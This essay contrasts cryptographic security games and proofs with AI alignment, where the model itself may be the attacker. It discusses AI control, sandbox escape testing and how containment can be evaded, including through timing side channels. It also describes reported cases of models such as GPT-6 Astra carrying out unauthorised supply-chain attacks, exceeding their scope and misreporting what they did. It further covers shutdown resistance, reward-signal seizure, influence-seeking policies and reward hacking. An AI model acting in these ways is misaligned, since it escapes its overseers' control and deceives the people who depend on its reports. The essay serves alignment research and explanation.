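# AI systems as their own adversary, and the limits of cryptographic attacker models

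## How cryptography describes an attacker

Cryptography is the study of how to communicate and compute safely in the presence of an opponent. Its oldest use is secrecy, such as keeping messages private when someone can tap the line. The field now also covers proving who sent a message, signing documents, and letting parties who distrust one another compute a joint result. Much of it relies on a kind of proof that Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali helped develop in the early 1980s as graduate students at Berkeley. The cryptographer defines what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack, then proves that no such attacker succeeds except with tiny probability.

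AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Alignment researchers would welcome the kind of assurances cryptography provides, but the opponent they fear may be the protected system itself. Whether the cryptographic description of an attacker can cover that case depends on what the description contains.

### One security game in full

Suppose an eavesdropper knows that a broker's next message will be either "buy" or "sell". An encryption scheme could make the secret key practically impossible to recover and still fail to protect this message, if the eavesdropper can recognise an encrypted "buy". In the standard test of an encryption scheme, the attacker therefore only has to tell apart the encryptions of two messages that the attacker picked. Because the attacker needs to achieve so little, a scheme that passes this test gives a strong guarantee.

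The test is called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. The plaintext is the message before encryption, and the ciphertext is the scrambled result. IND-CPA is a security game, which is a defined contest between attacker and system whose outcome decides whether security is broken. A referee program called the challenger runs the game.

1. The challenger draws a secret key at random and flips a fair coin. The attacker sees neither.
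2. The attacker sends messages of its choice to an encryption oracle, a component that encrypts each one under the secret key and returns the ciphertext. The attacker can pick each message after seeing the answers to the earlier ones.
3. The attacker submits two different messages of equal length. The challenger encrypts the first if the coin shows heads and the second if it shows tails, and hands over the ciphertext.
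4. The attacker may go back to the oracle for more encryptions, including encryptions of the two messages it has just submitted.
5. The attacker guesses heads or tails.

The two messages must be the same length because encryption does not hide length, so the attacker could otherwise tell which one was encrypted. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (Bellare and Rogaway, 2005) uses a version that allows the attacker slightly more. Every query is a pair of messages, and a single coin flip at the start decides whether the first or the second message is encrypted in every pair. To get an encryption of a particular message, the attacker submits it as both messages in a pair.

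An attacker that guesses at random is right half the time and has broken nothing. The measure of success is therefore the advantage, which compares the attacker's behaviour under the two outcomes of the coin:

advantage = Pr[attacker answers "tails" when the coin shows tails] − Pr[attacker answers "tails" when the coin shows heads]

Since the coin is fair, the probability of a correct guess works out at ½ + ½ × advantage. An attacker that is right three times in four has advantage ½, and one that is always right has advantage 1. (Some authors drop the factor of two and use the distance from ½ directly, which changes nothing of substance.)

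An attacker can defeat any scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The attacker submits messages X and Y in step 3, asks the oracle in step 4 to encrypt Y, and compares the two ciphertexts. If they match, the coin shows tails; otherwise, it shows heads. This method is never wrong, so the attacker gets an advantage of 1 with two queries. Bellare and Rogaway prove that it works against every encryption scheme that uses neither randomness nor memory, however good the underlying cipher, so a secure scheme must have many possible ciphertexts for each message.

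A scheme can also be insecure even if it encrypts the same message differently each time. One such scheme combines each message with a counter before encrypting it, using XOR, an operation in which equal bits cancel to zero. It fails because the attacker can predict the counter. The attacker first obtains the encryption of an all-zero message while the counter is 0. When the counter is 1, it submits two messages, the all-zero message and a message equal to 1, and receives the encryption of one of them. If the second was encrypted, it canceled the counter, so the cipher received zero again and produced the earlier ciphertext. The attacker's advantage is again 1. The underlying cipher is not at fault in either case, and a test that only checked whether an attacker could recover the key might have passed both schemes.

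### Polynomial time and negligible probability

No practical scheme keeps every attacker's advantage at exactly zero, because an attacker with enough computing time could try every key. A security claim therefore has to relate advantage to effort, and there are two usual ways to write it.

The concrete approach uses numbers to state an attacker's resources and its chance of success. In Bellare and Rogaway's example, an attacker that uses at most *t* computing cycles breaks the scheme with probability at most *t*/2²⁰⁰. An attacker with 2¹⁰⁰ cycles, far more than anyone has, would therefore succeed with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For IND-CPA, they count the attacker's running time, the number of its queries and the total length of those queries. Running time includes the size of the attacker's program, so a huge table of precomputed answers stored in the program counts toward it.

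The other way describes what happens as the defender raises a security parameter, a number such as key length that makes attacks require much more computation while adding little work for honest users. *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) calls an attacker efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter *n*. It calls a probability negligible if it eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial in *n*. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/*n*¹⁰ is not. A scheme passes the IND-CPA test if every efficient attacker has negligible advantage.

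The two definitions fit together because making polynomially many attempts doesn't raise a negligible chance of success to a meaningful one. If one attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, then *n*⁵ attempts succeed with probability at most *n*⁵/2ⁿ, which is still negligible. Increasing *n* also adds far more work for the attacker than for the honest user. Each extra bit of key doubles the number of keys to search, so going from 128 bits to 256 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, while the honest user's work grows by a modest factor. Defenders of AI systems have no equivalent number to increase, which is one reason the limit on the attacker's computation transfers badly to AI.

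### Proof by reduction

Nobody can check every efficient attacker one by one, so cryptographers use a reduction, a method for converting any successful attacker on the scheme into a program that solves a mathematical problem widely believed to be hard. If the problem really is hard, no efficient attacker can succeed.

Shoup works through a short example, the ElGamal encryption scheme. It uses a number system in which anyone can quickly raise a fixed element *g* to a power, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the power from the result. The receiver picks a secret number *x* and publishes gˣ. To send a message *m*, the sender picks a fresh random number *y* and transmits gʸ and *m* · gˣʸ, where gˣʸ masks the message. The receiver uses *x* to compute the mask from gʸ, then divides it out.

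The hard problem is telling a real mask, gˣʸ, from a random one, gᶻ, where *z* is an unrelated random number. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, no efficient program given gˣ and gʸ can do this with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

Suppose some efficient attacker A wins the guessing game against ElGamal with probability *p*. (A needs no encryption oracle here, since it can encrypt any message with the public key.) The reduction builds a program D that receives a triple and has to decide whether its third element is real. D gives the first element to A as the public key, and A replies with two messages. D flips a coin to choose one of them, multiplies it by the third element of the triple, and returns the product to A together with the second element. If A guesses the coin flip correctly, D answers "real".

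With a real triple, A is playing the original game, so D outputs "real" with probability *p*. With a random triple, the mask is uniformly random and the ciphertext carries no information about the coin, so A guesses correctly half the time and D outputs "real" with probability ½. D therefore distinguishes the two kinds of triple with advantage |*p* − ½|. The assumption implies that this advantage is negligible, so A does barely better than a coin flip.

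The result is conditional, because no one has proved that the Diffie–Hellman problem, or any other problem of the kind cryptography needs, is hard. Bellare and Rogaway concede that the term "provable security" is somewhat misleading, since the central step is usually choosing a model and definition, where there is nothing to prove. The reduction replaces doubt about a new scheme, which few people have examined, with doubt about an old problem that many have attacked without success.

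### What "for every attacker" buys

D only gives A inputs and reads its outputs, so D works whatever method A uses. A proof can therefore cover every attacker in a class, including those whose techniques nobody has thought of yet, and the defender doesn't have to predict the attacker's strategy.

Designers used to propose a scheme, look for attacks, patch whatever they found and start again, never knowing when they had finished. Bellare and Rogaway remark that it is hard to base a science on the knowledge that Don Coppersmith, a renowned codebreaker, thought about a mechanism and found no attack. A bound like *t*/2²⁰⁰, by contrast, does not depend on how clever the attacker is.

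The designer first commits to a scheme and, by custom, publishes it, keeping only the key secret. The attacker comes afterwards and may be designed specifically to attack that scheme. The attacker need not be malicious. Bellare and Rogaway point out that it may represent a run of unlucky circumstances with no intelligence behind it, because a protocol that survives a determined opponent will also survive noisy lines and careless programmers who send badly formatted messages.

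A security claim covers only a specific set of attackers, called the adversary class. Three limits define this class.

### The three limits

The limit on computation, described above, is optional in principle. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined perfect secrecy, which holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Under his definition, any given ciphertext must be equally likely whichever message the sender encrypted. This requires a key at least as long as all the messages put together, which is rarely practical.

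The second limit is on access. The IND-CPA attacker has only oracle access, which means it can send queries to a component and see the answers. It cannot read the key out of memory, watch the computation or choose the random numbers. *Formal Models for Cryptography* compares an oracle to an application programming interface, a set of calls that lets one program use another's functions without being able to perform them itself.

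Small changes in an attacker's access can decide whether an attack succeeds. ElGamal, for example, can be broken if the attacker also has a decryption oracle that decrypts any ciphertext except the one it has to identify. The attacker multiplies the second part of that ciphertext by *g* and submits the result. Because this is a different ciphertext, the oracle decrypts it and returns *g* times the hidden message. The attacker then divides by *g* to recover the message. The scheme and the attacker's computing power are unchanged, and the reduction to the Diffie–Hellman problem is still correct, but it covers only attackers without a decryption oracle.

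The third limit concerns corrupted parties, participants in a protocol whom the attacker controls or observes. In plain encryption the sender and receiver are honest and the attacker is an outsider, but in many protocols the threat comes from a participant. Bellare and Rogaway give the example of a divorcing couple, Alice and Bob, who want to settle by telephone who keeps the car. Alice could lie about the result of a coin toss, so she instead commits to a random bit by putting it in a kind of electronic envelope, where Bob cannot see it and she cannot change it. Bob then announces a bit of his own, Alice opens the envelope, and the XOR of the two bits decides who keeps the car. If they complete the exchange, one honest participant is enough to make the toss fair, because the other had to choose without knowing the honest bit. If both are corrupt, the protocol guarantees nothing, and there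 is no honest participant to protect.

With more participants, the definition has to specify how many the attacker can corrupt, and when. *On adaptive vs. non-adaptive security of multiparty protocols*, by Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues, distinguishes attackers that choose which participants to corrupt before the protocol starts from those that choose as it runs. Canetti's *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* also distinguishes attackers that only eavesdrop from those that can make corrupted participants deviate from the protocol in any way.

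### The assumption about everyone else

These limits all describe the attacker. The proofs also assume that every party outside the attacker's control runs the code that the designers specified. The definitions do not list this honest-code assumption among their parameters.

The IND-CPA game assumes that the challenger runs the specified code. In the first step the challenger draws the key uniformly at random, in the third it encrypts the chosen message with the specified algorithm, and the game gives it no way to do anything else. If a faulty key generator only ever produced one of a million keys, an ordinary computer could try them all in moments. The security theorem would still be true of the scheme on paper, but the deployed system would have no security. Models that allow corrupted parties exempt those parties from running the specified code, but the guarantee still depends on the remaining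 parties running it.

Bellare and Rogaway assume that the attacker cannot break into the machines that hold the keys, and that the rest of the system does its job. They defend this as a division of labour that leaves the machines to computer security specialists. The division is reasonable, but much depends on the rest of the system working as assumed. Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, warn that a single specification or programming error can make even the most secure cryptographic system completely insecure, and that no amount of unit testing (checking the pieces of a program one at a time) will uncover the weakness.

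### Trained models, agents and misalignment

Current AI systems are made differently from encryption programs. Engineers write the code that trains a model, but the training itself sets the parameters, the very large collection of numbers that determines what the model does. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a language model: initial training on a large body of text, then fine-tuning on labelled examples, then reinforcement learning based on rankings of the model's outputs. In use, the model takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next. The system uses these probabilities to pick a token, then repeats the process.

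An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. In an example from Villa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of unread email. The model writes a short program that fetches the messages through the email client, passes them back to the model and returns the summary to the user. A stranger's email thus becomes part of the model's input, and the model must avoid treating it as instructions.

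Their paper applies the security game to such systems. The attacker wins if it gets the model to produce a result that fails a test of helpfulness and harmlessness. A list of permissions replaces the limit on access, and specifies whether the attacker can see the model's internals, tamper with the training data, insert material into the input, or query the finished model. They also admit that no program can compute this test, whereas the IND-CPA game only requires comparing the attacker's guess with the result of a coin flip.

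A misaligned AI system pursues goals other than those its developers intended, and it may be very good at pursuing them. Villa and colleagues divide the field into safety, where the harm comes from the model's own "inabilities", and security, which guards against malicious actors "other than the model itself". A capable model with the wrong goal fits neither description. Their game includes the model's training and operation in the honest code, which runs as written.

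## What changes when the protected system is the threat

In encryption, the message, the people exchanging it, the eavesdropper and the key are separate. A misaligned AI system fills several of these roles at once, and another has no counterpart.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AI safety mindset*, which compares alignment with computer security, describes a simpler security problem in which a program performs a dangerous action only if it receives the right password. The builder locks the machine in a fortress with a single network cable and proves that the program can only reply "Yep" or "Nope".

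| Role | Password machine | AI model that may be misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Control over the dangerous action | The model's work and behaviour, and the people and property it can affect |
| Honest user | The one person who knows the password | Developers and users who give the model tasks |
| Attacker | An outsider sending guesses | The model |
| Secret key | A random 20-character password | Nothing comparable |
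| Interface | The network cable | The model's text output and the tools it operates |

The model is both the attacker and part of the asset being protected. It may also become the defender. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models.

Security usually depends on keeping the attacker away from the asset. Cryptographers can treat everyone without the key as hostile without hindering honest users, who have the key. Developers can't treat a model this way, because every tool they take away from it also limits the work they built it to do.

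### Why there is no key

A key works because the honest parties know it and the attacker doesn't, and they can replace it if it leaks. Developers can use a password to keep a model out of a particular server, just as they would a person. But the password protects only that server, and no password makes a model pursue the goals its developers intended.

The closest thing developers have to a secret key is knowing which situations are tests. If a model can't tell a test from real use, its behaviour in the test is good evidence of what it will do later. Unlike a key, this secret leaks through the test itself. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models getting better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem planted, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

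The effect of such a leak is hard to predict. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model that behaves well only when watched would probably do the opposite. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests are informative. But nobody can calculate how much a model's behaviour might differ outside the tests, whereas a cryptographer can calculate how much a longer key reduces the chance of a successful guess.

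AI developers do have one advantage over cryptographers, who have no say in what eavesdroppers want. Developers make the potential attacker themselves, so they can try to build a system that never attacks.

### Why a friendly system is hard to design

Yudkowsky argues that designing such a system strains the designer in much the same way as facing an intelligent attacker. A bridge builder has to find a design that stands up, but a cryptographer's design must withstand every attack the opponent can think of. This requirement makes it harder both to succeed and to know that one has succeeded.

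The same "every" applies when a system searches for the action that scores highest on some measure. Designers who expect it to choose a particular action are claiming that every other available action scores lower, including actions they haven't thought of. Yudkowsky's main example is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises a numerical reward signal. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI would then be following its definition, not malfunctioning.

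Designers may also be reluctant to look for such actions. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, suggested that an AI rewarded for improving the compression of its sensory data would take up science and art, since both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky replies that it would score far higher by building devices that emit encrypted streams of zeros and then reveal the key. Each stream looks random and hardly compresses until the key is known, when it compresses to almost nothing. He suspects that Schmidhuber's mind avoided searching for anything that would score higher than art and science, and he recommends that AI designers do as cryptographers already do and submit their designs to outsiders who have no wish to see them succeed.

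### Why containment comes second

Yudkowsky uses the password machine to argue against relying on a secure cage for an AI, even if friendliness is hard to design. The builder has proved which replies the program can give, but has overlooked how long it takes to give them. The program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker can find that character by timing the replies, then move on to the next, and the fortress does nothing to prevent this. With 95 possible characters, trying every 20-character password could take about 4 × 10³⁹ guesses, while the timing attack needs at most 1,900 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out network delays.

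Yudkowsky accepts that enough effort can stop even a major government from reading someone's files over the internet, so that it has to break in physically instead. But he thinks security against a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, is unobtainable, and that people who achieved it would struggle to know they had. Anyone who reads the system's output is part of the defences, and human brains have no security guarantee. Hardware also has unexpected channels, and researchers have used a computer's memory accesses to transmit on mobile phone frequencies. The most secure design he can suggest is a system that only reports whether mathematical statements are provable, with its output partly subject to an outside check. It could emit just 20 bits, which allows about a million different outputs, and he isn't sure that even this would be safe.

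Yudkowsky supports his argument with examples and a comparison to a mouse trying to contain a human, not with a proof. Some guarantees, such as Shannon's perfect secrecy, don't depend on the attacker's intelligence and would hold even against a superintelligent eavesdropper. His argument is much stronger against the assumptions around a proof, such as that the hardware leaks nothing and that nobody can manipulate the operators. It is also weaker when applied to models that are only somewhat better than people at finding weaknesses.

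He concludes that the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone or defeat its safety measures. A bunker may still be a sensible precaution in case that fails.

### The non-adversarial principle

*Non-adversarial principle*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, turns this into a design rule that designers should ensure human operators and an advanced AI never come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, designers should first think about how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then about how to guard it. If they don't trust the AI on the internet, they should build one that wouldn't act there even if connected, and still leave it disconnected. The essay compares the disconnection to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts down, even though no sensible operating plan includes a meltdown.

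An AI that looks for a way onto the internet and finds none has done no damage, but its safety depends on its designers having blocked every kind of route it might consider. They would do better to build an AI that doesn't run the search. Arbital argues that designers are responsible for every computation inside the machine, so a search for ways to outwit them is a design failure even if it finds nothing.

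The omnipotence test, which Yudkowsky calls the Omni Test, checks a design against this rule. The designer imagines that the AI suddenly knows everything and can do anything, then considers whether the result would be a disaster. If it would, only a lack of power is holding the AI back. The test removes the limits on computation, access and accomplices that a cryptographic proof relies on, so a design can pass only because of what the AI would choose to do. But nobody can run the test as an experiment, and even applying it in thought requires knowing the system's goals, which are in doubt for a trained model.

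The principle is also hard to implement, even for something as simple as a shutdown button. An AI with the task of fetching coffee can't fetch it once someone has shut it down, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown whatever its designers feel about the matter. Arbital works through some obvious repairs:

- If the designers reward the AI for having a button, it still wants nobody to press it.
- If they make it want the button pressed whenever the operators want that, it gains a reason to influence what the operators want.
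- If they make it want to shut down after someone presses the button, it may first create another program to fetch the coffee.

Even if the designers instead try to keep the AI from thinking about the button at all, a system that is good at modelling the world will tend to discover it, because the button is part of the world. Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

### Planning for a hostile model anyway

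AI developers have to decide what to do while that problem is unsolved, and their published plans account for the possibility that a model turns out to be hostile. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets out two lines of defence against misalignment in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. Training and oversight are meant to give the model the right goals, and monitoring and access controls are meant to limit the harm if that fails.

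OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching those industries' rigour is difficult for AI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company calls alignment training the first line of defence. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding reward hacks, in which a model scores well on a task by an unintended route. The guidelines also include sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that developers repeatedly attack to find gaps, tamper-proof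 records of agents' actions, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

The developers and Arbital name the same defences in the same order, but they disagree about how much the plan may depend on containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on sandboxing during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. As a model gains broader access after training, alignment and system-level controls become more important. Arbital's rule is that the plan should never need containment. OpenAI has a practical reason for its approach, since a model gets its goals from training and can't be trustworthy beforehand. Applied strictly, the non-adversarial principle would probably forbid training any powerful model whose goals nobody can predict.

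The two positions conflict over how to test the barrier. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents that the sandbox should isolate them from. Arbital advises designers never to run this kind of search. An instructed escape attempt is different from one that a model starts on its own, and it can reveal gaps before another model exploits them. But a failed attempt gives only limited reassurance, because a more capable model may try something that the testing models missed.

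Sources also disagree about what developers should do when the barrier stops a real attempt. Arbital's advice is to be astonished and find out which assumption was wrong. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), argues that developers should treat any attempt as a misalignment incident, even if they prevent it, and criticises OpenAI's guidelines for leaving this out. His earlier post *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* welcomes monitoring as an extra layer but rejects it as a lasting answer to models that keep trying to escape and get better at it. The two positions are compatible if developers respond to a blocked attempt by correcting the model. If they only repair the barrier, they are relying on security that Yudkowsky expects to fail eventually.

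### What current models appear to pursue

How much we must rely on containment depends partly on the goals of current models, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claimed that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, but this is a developer's assessment of its own product. According to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, later resigned and said that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough.

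The UK government's AI Security Institute got a less favourable result. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in the institute's simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

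That reasoning makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely in those runs. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the percentages are evidence about the underlying model but don't measure how often the released product would do this. It also cautioned that Astra may have recognised the simulation and, if so, might have seen the attack as part of an exercise.

OpenAI then found similar problems in the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled its planned October release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model exceeded its authorised scope without checking back and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become better at finishing tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said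 it was difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles.

The models may give too much weight to completing the assigned task and too little to the limits on how they may do it. That explanation is simpler than a secret plan of their own, which these results don't establish for either model. Such priorities would still count as misalignment, because the developers intended the limits to hold. A model with these priorities would probably fail the omnipotence test, since with unlimited power it could finish any task regardless of what anyone had forbidden.

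Tests before release can also miss this behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, then restored limited access. Its evaluations for the later GPT-6.2 models cover attempts to get around restrictions, misleading reports to users and unauthorised coordination between agents. But OpenAI acknowledges that no one can test a model in every situation it might encounter, and it still considers how well the results carry over to unfamiliar situations a central research question.

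## Optimization pressure as an adversary without malice

Optimization pressure is how strongly a search favours whatever scores highest. Training is one such search, which goes through possible settings of a model's parameters and keeps those that score well on some measure. A model that ignores its permissions to finish a task is at least pursuing the task, while the training that produced it has no goal. Training can still find the weak points in a developer's plans much as a hostile expert would.

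### How a search finds errors

Suppose a developer wants helpful answers from a model but can't measure helpfulness directly, so a program scores the answers instead. Each score is then a sum:

score = true quality + error

The program's score for an answer is the answer's quality plus an error, which is the amount by which the program overrates or underrates it. The errors may average out to zero over ordinary answers, which makes the program look accurate. Suppose the developer then generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can come top because it is very good or because the program overrates it, and usually both are true. The search compares only the total scores, so a point of error helps an answer as much as a point of quality.

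Suppose quality and error are unrelated and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The best of 1,000 scores will then be about 4.6 above average, and half of that will be error. If the program is less accurate and its errors have a standard deviation of 2, the best score will be higher, at about 7.2 above average, but true quality will account for only about 1.4 of it.

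A search that tries many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one can find answers that the scoring program overrates. An attacker would look for the same answers, but might find them by studying the program. Rare flaws matter because the search tries so many answers. If one answer in a million triggers a bug that awards the maximum score, a person who reads a few hundred answers will almost certainly never see it. A search through a million answers has a 63% chance of including at least one answer that triggers it, and will then choose an answer with the maximum score.

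The harm from optimization pressure depends on how common very large errors in the score are. If the errors follow a bell curve, a higher score still indicates higher quality on average, though less than the score suggests. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), this can change if the errors follow a power law, which makes very large errors much more common. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, a higher score among the top-scoring options goes with lower quality. A developer may not know which case applies, because ordinary testing produces few extreme errors.

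### A selection in which nobody deceives

The same thing can happen when developers select whole systems. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate policies, which are rules for deciding what a system does in each situation. Of these, 100 are good and pass the tests, while 10 are bad but pass because the tests have gaps, without any attempt at deception. The rest fail. If the developer picks at random from the 110 that passed, the chance of picking a bad one is 1 in 11.

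Testing more candidates doesn't help, because the developer still picks from a group in which 1 in 11 is bad. A harder task can raise that share. If only 1% of candidates are good and pass, and another 1% are bad and pass, half of those that pass are bad. A second test can lower it. Starting from 1 in 11, if the second test rejects nine in ten of the remaining bad candidates and keeps all the good ones, the chance of picking a bad one falls to 1 in 101. If it misses the same bad candidates as the first test, the chance stays at 1 in 11.

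These percentages are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an essay on AI and security, quotes an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about bad policies that seek influence. Training tries out huge numbers of policies and refines those that perform well, and a policy that seeks influence would perform well because that is a way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would come across such a policy.

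If some of the ten bad policies were influence-seekers, the developer's chance of picking a bad one would still be 1 in 11. Afterwards, though, a policy that passed by luck will fail whenever it meets a situation it handles badly, whereas one that passed on purpose can wait for a good moment to act.

The example simplifies training by treating it as a random draw of finished policies. In practice, developers mostly use gradient descent, which adjusts one set of parameters in small steps that improve the score. Some bad policies may be much easier or harder for gradient descent to reach than their share of all policies suggests.

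### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, using the example of a regulator who cares about a goal but has to make decisions using an imperfect metric for it.

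In the **regressional** form, the regulator selects for a high metric and so also selects for noise, as in the bell-curve example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact metric. The regulator can correct for it by expecting less of high scorers, but lowering every score by the same proportion doesn't change which candidate ranks first.

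In the **extremal** case, selection moves into a region where the metric and the goal are no longer related as the regulator observed. A straight line may fit the data well within the observed range and badly beyond it. The measurement itself can also change, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for.

In the causal form of Goodhart's law, the regulator's own action breaks the link between metric and goal. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the metric without teaching them anything. Someone who uses wind speed measurements to place windmills may build so many that they slow the wind.

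In the adversarial case, another agent exploits the metric for its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent that learns which metric the regulator uses and acts before the regulator selects. For example, a supplier might know that a buyer overvalues a glossy finish, and put it on the products with the highest profit margin. The finish does nothing for the supplier until the buyer starts choosing. In other cases, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. In colonial India, the British authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

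Only the adversarial form requires an opponent. The other three can cause failures when a developer uses a search program to optimize an imperfect metric.

### Experiments on reward models

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Training then adjusts the chatbot in search of answers that the reward model rates highly, although the reward model only imperfectly measures what people want.

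Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as that search gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its score as the true quality of an answer. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

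The researchers optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores guide changes to the model's parameters. The researchers measured how far each method had moved from the original model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. For best-of-*n*, it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 6 for 1,000 answers and about 10 for 60,000.

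Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The original model's score is set to zero, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than the original model's. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The proxy's scores keep rising past the peak, so a developer with only the proxy would see steady improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

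Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the loss set in more slowly. More training data helped as well, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, even though a larger model might be expected to exploit the proxy more. The researchers compared only these two sizes, and both are very small by today's standards.

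Normally distributed error in the proxy can't by itself explain why the gold score falls, because the gold score would still always rise with the proxy's score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For instance, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. They thought their models were too weak for the adversarial form to occur, and warned that the curves might no longer hold for models able to manipulate the proxy.

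Their set-up also leaves out the gap between the answers people choose and what they really want. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

### Newer evidence

Later researchers found the same pattern in other settings. Some newer training methods use the human comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with the language model GPT-4 replacing the gold model as judge. Correcting for answer length, an obvious loophole, didn't solve the problem and might have made it worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar decline past a critical point across a wide range of environments and reward functions.

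Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified model of the problem, a limit on the true improvement that any method can achieve:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum comes from counting answers. The comparisons include at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant, and give no information about any others. The best of *N* draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log *N*) above average, so no method can use the data to do better than this with *N* = 2*pM*.

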